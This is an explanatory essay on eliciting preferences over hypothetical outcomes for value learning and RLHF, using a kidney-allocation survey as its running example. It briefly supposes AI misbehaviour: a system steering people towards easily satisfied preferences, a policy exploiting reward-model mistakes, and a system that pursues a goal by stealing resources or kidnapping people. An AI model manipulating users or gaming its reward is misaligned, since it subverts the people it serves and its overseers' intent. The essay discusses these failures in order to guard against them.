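# Eliciting stable preferences over hypothetical outcomes from what people say, for value learning

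## Value learning and stated preferences

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from evidence about them, so that an AI system can take the result as its objective. The evidence may come from what people do, what they have written, or how they answer a researcher's questions. Answers are especially useful because a question can be about anything, including a situation that nobody has ever been in. But people give answers on matters where they hold no view, and they often form a preference while answering. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace this weakness through sixty years of behavioural science. Anyone who wants to train a system on such answers therefore needs a way to tell whether a preference existed before the question.

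The case for having a system learn its objective starts with how badly a hand-written one can go wrong. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a very capable system told to find a way to remove cancer cells from a body without harming the patient. Stealing resources and kidnapping people as test subjects are both compatible with that goal. Adding prohibitions does not help much, since the system then takes the nearest route the rules still allow. Soares also considers a system that learns from labelled outcomes, as an image classifier learns from labelled pictures. If the training data contain happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, a simple generalisation is that human-shaped things professing happiness are valuable. The system might then build mechanical figures that imitate happiness, because the data included no such figures with low ratings.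 He concludes that a safe learner would have to notice the dimensions on which it has no data and ask its operators about them. Many of these questions will be about outcomes that have not happened.

Preferences can also be inferred from what people do, but only for situations they have been in. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, under the name of revealed preference, and inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning methods, looks for a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay, argues that a system trained to imitate people can at best match them, whereas a system with a good utility function could do better for people than they could do themselves. The second kind of system is also likely to bring about outcomes on which nobody's past choices have any bearing. Some outcomes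 that are already achievable would be unethical to test; for example, a researcher cannot let a patient die to see how an onlooker would have chosen.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate the gap with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will hit several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. Suppose a system has seen a person judge only common situations, in which one of the tracks is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. Someone who counts lives and someone who refuses to cause harm by acting would give the same verdicts in all of these. They disagree only when the train is on the track with more people and the other track isn't empty, which hardly ever happens.

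The team's method, ReQueST, generates such cases as imagined sequences of events, asks the user to label them, and uses the labels to train a reward model, which scores outcomes as the user would. It favours sequences whose scores are most uncertain, those with very high or very low predicted scores, and those unlike anything the user has labelled so far. In a navigation task, the method learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and the agent trained on the result never entered one, while agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. But programs stood in for users in these experiments, and the set-up assumes that the user knows the reward of any state shown. The result therefore supports asking about well-chosen hypotheticals if the user has an answer, but the experiments did not test whether real people do.

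### Preferences, utilities and answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person rates one thing above another. Theorists usually add two requirements. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or values them equally. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When preferences meet both requirements, one can normally assign every option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. These numbers, called utilities, only represent the preferences and do not measure pleasure, as utility did for earlier economists. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. An interval scale also gives meaning to the size of the gaps between them, but it requires further assumptions, usually about how the person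 would choose between gambles.

A hypothetical outcome is a described situation that the respondent has only imagined. A verbal report is anything the respondent says or marks in reply, whether a choice, a rating, a priority or a reason. A stated preference is a preference inferred from such a report. Elicitation is the process of describing the outcomes, asking about them and recording the answers.

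According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people seem to have preferences over things they can never choose between, such as winning one lottery prize rather than another, and asking them is one way to learn these preferences. A researcher can treat the answer as behaviour, like any other choice, or as an introspective report by someone with privileged access to her own mind. The introspective reading makes sense only if there is something in the mind to report. Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on building a utility function from a person's scattered judgements, takes a middle position in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. He argues that few of a person's preferences are present at any moment and that most stay in the background until a question brings them to mind. He would also ask people about new problems, such as whether a tribe of Neanderthals discovered today should have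 human rights, and take their first reaction, before the questioning can change them. When a reader asked whether this reveals hidden preferences or forces people to choose, Armstrong answered that it does a bit of both. He expects answers to novel questions to contradict one another more often than answers to familiar ones, depending on phrasing and timing, but he doesn't expect them to be random.

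A person's preferences can have different kinds of gaps. Sometimes she has not thought about two options, but reflection could settle the comparison in only one way, and a good question leads her to discover what she prefers. Sometimes she could settle it in several ways, and being asked may help decide which. She cannot settle some comparisons at all; the encyclopedia's example is a choice between the death of two acquaintances and the death of one friend. A form that accepts only "A" or "B" collects an answer in every case, and the answers don't show which kind of gap was present.

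### A choice between two patients

Kidney allocation makes the difficulty concrete. A donated kidney is often compatible with more than one waiting patient, and somebody has to decide who gets it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people recruited online pairs of fictional patients and asked which of the two should receive the only available kidney. One of their pairs looked like this:

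| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life expected from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Expected weekly hours of work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | normal | overweight |

Both patients are hypothetical, so the respondent has to imagine one who lives on and another who may not. Pairwise choice is a popular format for eliciting moral preferences, according to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people reason about the same kind of decision. Researchers include non-medical features because earlier surveys found that members of the public consider some of them, such as dependents and criminal record, morally relevant.

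In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), Freedman and colleagues pooled all their survey respondents' comparisons of patients into one set of scores, which they used to set priorities in a simulated kidney exchange. With a single fixed set of scores, the algorithm will always save a patient with a higher-scoring profile over one with a lower-scoring profile, however divided the respondents were.

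### Stability, coherence and validity

Suppose a respondent chooses Patient A over Patient B. Her answer is stable if she gives it again later, when nothing relevant has changed. Her answers are coherent if they fit together as the assumed kind of preference requires. For example, if she ranks A above B and B above a third patient, C, she should also rank A above C. Her answers are valid if they reflect what she values in this choice. Stability and coherence don't prove validity, but they are easily mistaken for proof, partly because they are much easier to check.

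A person's ratings can be stable and consistent without reflecting what she values, as a case from Ghafouri and colleagues shows. Developers of a chatbot ask people to rate its replies for helpfulness, and one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She rates the fuller reply higher today and would do so again next month. Her ratings are never circular either, because replies can be ranked by how much information they contain. But suppose she would value comfort in a reply to someone in distress. Her ratings would not reflect this, and neither repeating the questions nor looking for contradictions would reveal the problem. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, one has to find out how people interpret the criterion, for instance by interviewing them.

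A respondent who changes an answer has not necessarily misreported a preference. Someone who sees two patients as nearly equal may choose A on Monday and B on Thursday. Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people about the same pairs over two weeks, and some answers to the contested pairs did change. Incoherence is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball, and considers everything else equal. Each preference is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle.

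Defenders of transitivity reply that such a person is open to exploitation, because a dealer could charge her a little for each swap and lead her round the circle forever. Donald Davidson went further and held that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefer", as it is of "longer than". Critics object that the exploitation argument assumes she will pay something for every swap, whatever she has already paid. If her answers form a cycle, no single utility scale fits them all, but they may still accurately record how she compares things.

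### From choices to utilities

Since people do not always answer alike, a method that infers utilities from choices needs room for variation. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their utilities, u_A and u_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If the utilities are equal, the exponential is 1 and the chance is 50%. If A's utility is higher by 1.1, then exp(−1.1) is about 0.333, and 1/1.333 gives a chance of about 75%. A difference of 2.2 gives about 90%.

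An outcome's utility can in turn be a weighted sum of its features. Boerstler and colleagues fitted such a model to each respondent, with an attribute weight for how much each patient feature counts in that person's choices. For example, an invented respondent might give 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.8 for each elderly dependent, 0.1 for each year of waiting, and nothing for work or body weight. Patient A in the table then has a utility of 2.5 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 4.6, and Patient B has a utility of 2.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.5. The difference is 1.1, so the model predicts that this respondent will choose Patient A about three times in four.

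Choices between pairs do not fully determine a person's utilities. Adding 100 to both utilities leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference. The scale of the utilities is also uncertain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Because β multiplies the utilities, someone who sees a small difference and answers carefully can produce the same choices as someone who sees a large difference and answers carelessly.

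A 75% rate of choosing Patient A can have different causes. One person may lean towards A but waver. In a pooled survey, three-quarters of the respondents may be certain of A and the rest equally certain of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices from people with differing preferences cannot identify how those preferences are distributed, and that doing so would require rankings of three or more options. A respondent may also pick A under three wordings out of four only because of the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a 75% rate can reflect a real but weak preference, but they object to fitting the same model when the variation comes from superficial features of the question or when there is no underlying preference.

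### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The largest use of these ideas is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first fine-tune a language model on good replies written by people. They then show annotators two replies to the same prompt and record which one each annotator prefers. Next they train a reward model, often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single score, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally they train the language model to produce replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point, since it might otherwise learn to produce replies that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes. An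 early demonstration, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), found that people preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. Ghafouri and colleagues spell out the procedure's assumptions that each annotator has a preference about the replies, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal where annotators disagree.

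Researchers have argued for some time over the pooling, because disagreement may reflect real differences in values as well as label noise. Ghafouri and colleagues think the other two assumptions should be examined first, since there is no point in working out how to combine answers that may not be preferences. They grant that the assumptions are reasonable when one reply is plainly better than the other. An annotator can also read both replies in full, while the kidney respondent has five lines about each of two strangers and must imagine the rest. But developers increasingly ask annotators about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, and these judgments are much more like choosing between the two patients.

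## Deciding which preferences the answers should reveal

When a respondent picks Patient A over Patient B, the researcher has to decide what that answer is evidence of. The researcher can take it as it stands, so that a system trained on it should favour A, or treat it as a clue to what the respondent would say if she knew more and had thought the case over. A third option is to treat it as one of many small judgements, some of them in conflict, and try to build a utility function from them all. These targets can differ for the same person. Suppose she picks A partly because B is overweight, and would be embarrassed to discover this. Her answer as given includes her reaction to body weight, but her answer after reflection would probably leave it out. In a constructed utility function, the reaction's influence would depend on how strongly she objects to it.

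Researchers usually train reward models on people's answers as given. This requires the least interpretation, but whatever happened to influence the answers also influences the model. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. A choice by someone who has watched a relative wait for a kidney counts as much as one by someone rushing through the survey.

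Using the answer a person gives after reflection is more attractive when her first answer rests on a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe proposals for systems that would satisfy a person's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more, or even if she thought harder. If her preference changes because she has learned a fact, there is good reason to think the later preference is better. But people's preferences also change because they drift, get used to bad circumstances, or decide to live differently, and then nothing shows that the later preference is better informed. Armstrong similarly worries that very long reflection might end in a random walk. Anyone who chooses this target therefore has to specify how much reflection to allow and what kind.

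### Partial preferences and one-step hypotheticals

Armstrong himself proposes constructing a utility function from partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison someone makes, within her mental model of a situation, between two versions of that situation that differ in only one respect. For example, she might prefer being rich to being poor, or prefer not to walk down an alley where someone might mug her. The model leaves out most of the world.

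In his formal version, a mental model contains variables, such as the number of dependents a patient has. A state s gives values for some of the variables and leaves the others open, and a further function links each state to the possible worlds it describes. The person's judgement is a function J that takes two states and returns a number, with

J(s₁, s₂) = −J(s₂, s₁)

A positive number means that she considers s₁ better than s₂. Its size represents the strength of the preference, which Armstrong admits is difficult to define. For the kidney respondent, s₁ might be "the kidney goes to a patient with two dependents" and s₂ "the kidney goes to a patient with one". If J(s₁, s₂) is 0.8, then J(s₂, s₁) is −0.8. J has no value for states that she has never compared, whereas a value of zero would mean that she had compared them and preferred neither.

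One reader doubted that it was safe to assume even this much structure. A person may prefer an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow, which seems to break the rule that swapping the states only reverses the sign. Including the day, or what she has eaten recently, in the description of the state fixes this. The reader accepted the fix but was still uneasy, because people who overlook a relevant condition in such a simple case will probably overlook others, and an AI built on the formalism might too.

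A person has few of these comparisons in mind at any moment, so Armstrong would elicit them with one-step hypotheticals, which are short descriptions that lead someone to model a situation and judge it. The situation can be remote from the person's life, as in "imagine that you and your family are in space", but the description can't be a long briefing, because that could change the person's opinion. Armstrong also wants each question to be the first one asked in the period under study, which could be as long as a week.

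Even a short question can set off a long chain of reasoning. Armstrong gives an example from the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. Suppose ten firefighters could rescue a relic said to be part of the True Cross, with a 10% chance that all ten would die. He does not believe the story, but he values the relic as a medieval object that millions of people might appreciate. He treats the risk as equivalent to one certain death, considers that firefighters accept such risks but are probably young, and decides against sending them. He does not count this verdict as a partial preference, because it draws on several partial preferences and his views about how to combine them. Someone who immediately thinks that no object is worth a life has made a single comparison. The two answers look the same on a form that records only "don't send them".

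Armstrong then imagines a map that covers all such questions. It takes a possible question at a possible time and returns the mental model that the question would call up, along with the person's judgement in that model. She does not have to reply, so the preference is the judgement in her head. A verbal report is evidence of that judgement, and good evidence if she is likely to be candid. Nobody could ask one person that many questions, so the AI has to estimate the map.

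### Building the utility function

Armstrong offers one possible method for the next stage, synthesis. The AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group so that it can be used to compare any two possible worlds, though only on that group's narrow criterion. For example, a fear of mugging might become a general dislike of violence and theft. The AI then puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up, giving more weight to those the person holds more strongly. Conflicting preferences can stay in, and the sum determines the compromise between them.

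People also have preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. Armstrong calls these meta-preferences, and they raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to. Suppose a respondent favours Patient A by 0.5 for the extra years of life and by 0.4 because B is overweight, but favours B by 0.7 for the longer wait. Nothing else about the patients matters to her. The total is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.2 in favour of A, so she picks A. But she also firmly believes that nobody's body weight should count against them. If this meta-preference removes the 0.4, the total becomes −0.2 and the synthesis favours B. The system would then act against her actual answer because of her belief about body weight. This may well be what she would want, but it depends on the researcher having judged correctly how firmly she holds the belief, because in Armstrong's scheme a weak meta-preference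 can lose to a strong ordinary preference.

Armstrong does not think people have utility functions, but he wants the output to be one because he expects it to remain stable if an AI modifies itself and because it is easier to carry over to new situations. He describes the function as constructed rather than discovered, and he aims only for an adequate one. When he set out the plan, he gave it a 10% chance or slightly more of working and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would help other approaches.

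Much of the difficulty lies in extending partial preferences to all possible worlds. One reader said he valued positive conscious experiences but had no way of telling which physical systems have them, and doubted that standard machine learning could work it out. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. He thought the problem belonged to an earlier step, in which the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to. He later worked on a related problem called concept extrapolation, which AXRP's podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) explains as extending a concept sensibly to different situations.

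For the same reason, his synthesis gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations. If plants were conscious, for instance, it isn't clear that they would still be plants in the sense people now mean. This is prudent, but it limits the method's use for hypothetical outcomes, because it gives the least weight to people's quick reactions to outcomes far from anyone's experience, where an AI needs the most guidance.

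### When the question creates the preference

Armstrong accepts that asking a question can create a preference where there was none, and that longer questioning can create more extreme ones. The reader who asked whether his questions force people to choose was thinking of someone who answers the question about Neanderthals more or less at random, then finds reasons for her answer and sticks to it to be consistent. Armstrong replied that the later rationalising is not relevant, because he does not intend anyone to ask all these questions. The AI estimates how she would respond to each question if it came first, so her answer about Neanderthals can't influence her other answers.

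This deals with the influence of one question on the next, but not with the influence of a question's wording on its own answer. If she has no view about Neanderthals and a certain wording would lead her to grant them rights, a perfect estimate of her answer will include the effect of that wording. When different wordings produce contradictory answers, Armstrong regards the pattern of contradictions as useful information. It is, but someone still has to decide whether to average the answers, discard them or trust one wording over another. The AI also has to learn to make its estimates from real people's answers to real questions, and any effect those questions have on people will affect the estimates.

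On Armstrong's account, a person has a disposition, before being asked, to judge in a certain way when asked in a certain way. A researcher can be right or wrong about that disposition, so there is something to measure. But most people mean more than this when they say that someone preferred A all along. The difference matters because there is evidence, covered in a later section, that people often construct preferences while answering.

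The problem is worse if the system that asks the questions also acts on the answers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them, so the preferences a system is trying to learn can change, partly because of the system itself. If alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects its users may count as no more aligned than one that shapes what they want. Armstrong also recognises that a system that will later maximise the utility function it is learning has an incentive to steer people towards answers that are easy to satisfy. He proposes designing the learning process so that the system gains nothing from steering them. This protects against deliberate steering, but a question can also influence people when nobody benefits from it.

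### The argument against preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an AI system should not target people's preferences, except in narrow tasks. They object that a preference only ranks one option above another and does not include the reason, and that it may stand for a disposition to choose, a liking, or an overall judgement. Suppose two respondents pick Patient A, one because he has more dependents and the other because he would live longer. They have the same preference about this pair, but they will disagree about a patient who has many dependents and only a few years to live. A researcher needs to know their reasons to predict how either of them would judge a new case.

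Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model a decision as a process that begins before the respondent has a preference. She evaluates the patients on each concept that matters to her, such as need or fairness, then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can and decides accordingly. Sometimes she cannot weigh them. Their example is a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function has to rank these options or treat them as equal, but their model doesn't have to do either.

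They also argue that people's preferences depend too much on circumstances to serve as a target. Someone who has adapted to an oppressive society may want very little, and a system that satisfied her preferences would help keep her oppressed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods of training language models treat preferences as uniform and static, even when their designers set out to accommodate a variety of values.

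Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is a good assistant, who admits to being unsure what the user wants and does not claim to know which option is best when the choice is hard. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this. Annotators usually judge how well a reply meets a standard such as harmlessness, and the system can learn the standard from their answers.

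On this view, a question has to make clear which kind of judgement the respondent should give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say that they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Those answers show what users would enjoy, but they do not settle whether the model should generate such stories once legal and moral considerations count. Likewise, the same respondent may answer "Which patient would you save?" and "Which patient should a fair hospital save?" differently without contradicting herself.

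There are still good reasons to elicit preferences, some of which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give themselves. A utility function is compact, whereas a list of comparisons between entire histories of the world would be enormous and give little help with a choice not on the list. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade one value off against another, so a single scale may be all that a system needs. Targeting social standards instead would still require elicitation, because somebody has to ask people what a good assistant or a fair hospital would do, and their answers could be just as unstable as their choices between patients.

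The disagreement with Armstrong is mainly about gaps in preferences. He expects events would push an agent without a utility function towards having one, and he would rather start with an adequate function than leave the result to chance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that rational agents do not need complete preferences. They suggest designing a system that ranks outcomes within each task but not between tasks, which would also remove its incentive to talk users into setting it easier tasks. They concede that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale. If they are right, a researcher can simply record that a respondent was unable to compare two outcomes, but if Armstrong is right, something will have to fill that gap later, and it may not be anything the respondent said.

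### Why behaviour does not determine values

Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because of an earlier result about what observers can learn from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. Her reward function R scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1. Her planner p turns R into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what she does in each situation, so p(R) = π.

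They then make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows how the environment works and knows the person's entire policy, including what she would do in situations she will never meet. Further observation would be useless, because the observer can already predict everything she does. The observer only has to work out which planner and which reward function produce that policy.

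Any pair of a planner and a reward function that produces the policy π fits the evidence perfectly. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output π regardless. The policy therefore does not rule out any reward function. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an AI does to help, its shortfall from the best possible result will be at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function it cannot rule out.

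The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair, and they consider three pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a human being:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs π | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
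| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

All three pairs produce π, and all three have short programs. Given the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, very little extra code is needed to apply its planner to its reward function, which yields π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the pairs in the table. So none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair had a one-character name, but only if they already knew the correct pair.

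Choosing the simplest explanation does not even determine whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. In every sensible account of a person, one can reverse both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of whatever the reward function favours. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that a sensible account is more complex than the three in the table. A sensible account would have to include precise facts about biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as rational, and people disagree about that and sometimes change their minds. These are good reasons to believe the conjecture, but even if it were false, simplicity would still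 not favour the sensible account over its mirror image.

Being unable to choose between theories that make identical predictions does little harm in physics, but with preferences it matters as soon as an AI acts on one of them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny angels push particles around exactly as relativity predicts. Either theory could be used to calculate an orbit. For preferences, a reader of the essay gave the example of people who don't take heroin. Since they would be happy after trying it and would seek more, an AI could conclude that they want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it. Another AI could predict exactly the same behaviour while concluding that they don't want it. Only the first AI would try to supply them with heroin.

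Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about how values relate to behaviour, which nobody can derive from observation alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention, so that a poor decision made in a hurry is weaker evidence of what someone values than a decision made after long thought. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want. They consider two specific assumptions about how a person improves over time, and under each they either prove guarantees for methods of inferring the person's preferences or show that no guarantee is possible. Assumptions like these are far more specific than a general preference for simplicity, and an observer has to justify them on other grounds.

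### Three respondents who choose A

Answering a question is behaviour, so the result applies to surveys as well. Suppose a form shows Patient A on the left and Patient B on the right, and three people choose A. The first prefers A and says so. The second prefers B but always names the option he doesn't prefer. The third has no preference and picks whichever patient is on the left. These three correspond roughly to a sensible pair, its mirror image, and the planner that ignores the reward function.

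| Respondent | Prefers | A on the left | Same form again | B on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | A | A | A | A |
| Contrary | B | A | A | A |
| Left-picker | neither | A | A | B |

Repeating the form does not separate these three, although it would soon expose someone who was guessing. Swapping the patients' positions exposes the person who always picks the one on the left. It does not rule out indifference, because an indifferent person could get through the form quickly by following some other rule, such as choosing whichever patient has more dependents. The researcher can test for particular rules one at a time, but another rule will always fit all the answers so far.

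Repeating, reordering or rewording the questions cannot expose the contrary respondent. When asked which patient should *not* get the kidney, the truthful respondent names B. The contrary respondent thinks A should not get it, says the opposite, and also names B. Only an assumption can exclude him, and the obvious one is that people generally say what they think.

Assuming that expressions of regret are accurate can show what someone values, but not whether she pursues it competently. *Normative assumptions: regret*, an online essay that uses the same division into planner and reward, considers someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal chances. She says that she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Under the assumption, she values the sword more, but she might still intend to lie about it and be so bad at lying that she tells the truth. Suppose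 she also tries to get the sword when she has the chance, and does the equivalent in many variants of the situation. Explaining all this as incompetence would require a different kind of incompetence for each type of decision, so simplicity favours the ordinary explanation. Repetition and simplicity therefore help, but only once the honesty assumption is in place.

The assumption is also false in some settings. A person who thanks a beloved but formal relative for a present may not mean it, and *Why we need a theory of human values* notes that nobody expects honest answers about values in a courtroom or a political debate. One might train a system to recognise insincere answers from examples that people have labelled as lies, but *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* points out that these labels are also people's answers, so the method still relies on asking people, this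 time about which answers are lies.

The same essay shows that calling an effect a "bias" depends on an assumption about what matters. In a standard experiment, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In a variant, the seller compliments or insults them first, and in another they also know that the exchange will be broadcast. Suppose their offers change by the same amount each time. Most people would call the effect of the number a bias, but would see nothing irrational in refusing to reward an insult in public. The offers alone do not justify this distinction. People make it because they think a person can care about dignity and reputation but not about random numbers. The essay proposes teaching a system to recognise important emotions and the stories people tell about themselves before it interprets their answers, though it concedes that this also means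 learning from human labels.

People who answer an anonymous kidney survey have little reason to say the opposite of what they think, and most researchers will rightly ignore the possibility that they do. But the researchers' confidence comes from what they already believe about people, and a larger sample would not add to it. Respondents who always pick the left option are a more realistic concern, and researchers can easily check for them.

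### How beliefs and values mix

Even an honest answer can mislead, because choices depend on what people believe as well as on what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She matches his bet, and the better hand wins the money. Alice may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. Her values are opposite in the two explanations, but in both she acts sensibly given her beliefs.

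The same thing happens with hypothetical outcomes whenever the description leaves something uncertain. Suppose a survey asks how good it would be for a country to sign a treaty. On a shared scale where a broken treaty is worth 0, one respondent values a kept treaty at 10 but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other side will keep it. Another values a kept treaty at 5 and puts the chance at 60%. The value of signing is the chance multiplied by the value:

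0.3 × 10 = 3 and 0.6 × 5 = 3

Both respondents would sign rather than accept an alternative worth 2, and both would decline if the alternative were worth 4. As long as their beliefs stay the same, no choice between signing and a certain alternative will distinguish them. A researcher who assumed everyone put the chance at 50% would conclude that each values a kept treaty at 6, which is too low for the first respondent and too high for the second. The error would show up if a new inspection scheme guaranteed compliance and the alternative were worth 7. The first respondent would then sign and the second would not, but a system trained on the researcher's estimate would decline for both.

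The value of an option to someone who is unsure about the state of the world is its average reward across the possible states, weighted by the probability she gives each one. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses this formula to analyze learning from comparisons mathematically, and traces how an incorrect model of the environment causes errors in beliefs, which then cause errors in the learned reward.

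*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides evidence that the judgements people give in RLHF also depend on what they believe about the capabilities of the system that will learn from them. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer it to take a longer, safer route, even if a more capable robot should take the short one. In one study, priming human participants with information changed both their beliefs and their stated preferences. Theoretical analysis and simulated experiments showed that a mismatch between labellers' beliefs and the system's real abilities can lead to worse behaviour. The work did not include training a full system on human labels, so it does not establish how much harm such mismatches do in practice.

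The simplest precaution is to ask about beliefs separately. The treaty survey could ask how likely the other side is to comply, and then how good signing would be if compliance were certain. The first respondent would answer 30% and 10, and the second 60% and 5. As a check, the product of the two numbers should match the value the respondent gives to signing. If someone says 30% and 10 but values signing at 6, she may not have treated compliance as certain, or she may value signing in itself, perhaps as a gesture of good will. The researcher still needs assumptions, since a stated probability is also a verbal report, but the separate question can help locate problems in the answers.

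Armstrong's synthesis relies on the same separation. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI should record his desires to be happy and respected. If he is wrong about what the relationship would bring, the AI should steer him away from it. To do this, the AI has to know which part of his wish is a belief.

### What to write down before asking

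Because nobody can derive normative assumptions from observation, *Normative assumptions: regret* treats them as part of the definition of what a person values. A researcher who chooses them after seeing the answers can dismiss any unwelcome answer as a bias. It is safer to commit to them in advance. For the kidney survey, the researcher would need to write down at least the following:

- What the answers are meant to show. They could be first reactions, evidence of what people would say after reflection, or material for a synthesis. The researcher should also decide whether the question is about the respondent's own wishes or about what a fair hospital should do.
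- Why respondents can be expected to tell the truth. An anonymous stranger has little to gain by misleading anyone, but a relative of someone on the waiting list might.
- Which changes should make no difference to the answer. The position of the patients on the form clearly should not. A week's delay should not either, unless the respondent has learned or reconsidered something in the meantime.
- Whether every pair has an answer. If some do not, the form needs a way to say "I can't compare them", and the analysis needs a way to handle it that does not amount to treating the patients as equal.
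- What respondents believe about anything the form leaves out. Someone may favour a patient with dependents for the dependents' sake, or because she expects that patient to take better care of the new kidney. The form can state the relevant fact or ask what she thinks it is.
- How people make mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random slips but has no term for a habit of picking the left-hand patient.
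- How far the answers extend. Choices between pairs of adults may say something about other pairs of adults. Using them to decide between an adult and a child, or to allocate a different organ, requires a further assumption that the survey itself does not test.

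## Describing outcomes and choosing the form of the question

In a survey about which of two patients should get a kidney, the researcher decides which features of the patients to list and which values those features can take, and the respondent imagines the rest. The researcher also decides which kinds of answer to accept, such as a choice, a number, a sum of money or a statement that the patients cannot be compared. These decisions limit what a system can learn from the survey, even if respondents answer honestly.

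### Which features to list

Researchers have used different numbers of features to describe kidney patients. Boerstler and colleagues used four in one study and five in another. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues used three in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), and Keswani, Cousins and colleagues used eight in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025).

| Design | Features of each patient |
|---|---|
| McElfresh and colleagues | Age, alcohol consumption, young dependents |
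| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | Decades of life gained (0, 1, 2), child dependents (0, 1, 2), daily drinks before diagnosis (0, 2, 4), past serious crimes (0, 1, 2) |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Years of life gained (0, 5, 10, 20, 25), elderly dependents (0 to 3), years waiting (1, 3, 5, 7), weekly work hours afterwards (0 to 50, in tens), body weight (underweight to very morbidly obese) |
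| Keswani and colleagues | Years of life gained, child dependents, daily drinks before diagnosis, past violent crimes, body weight, weekly work hours afterwards, years waiting, chance of rejecting the kidney |

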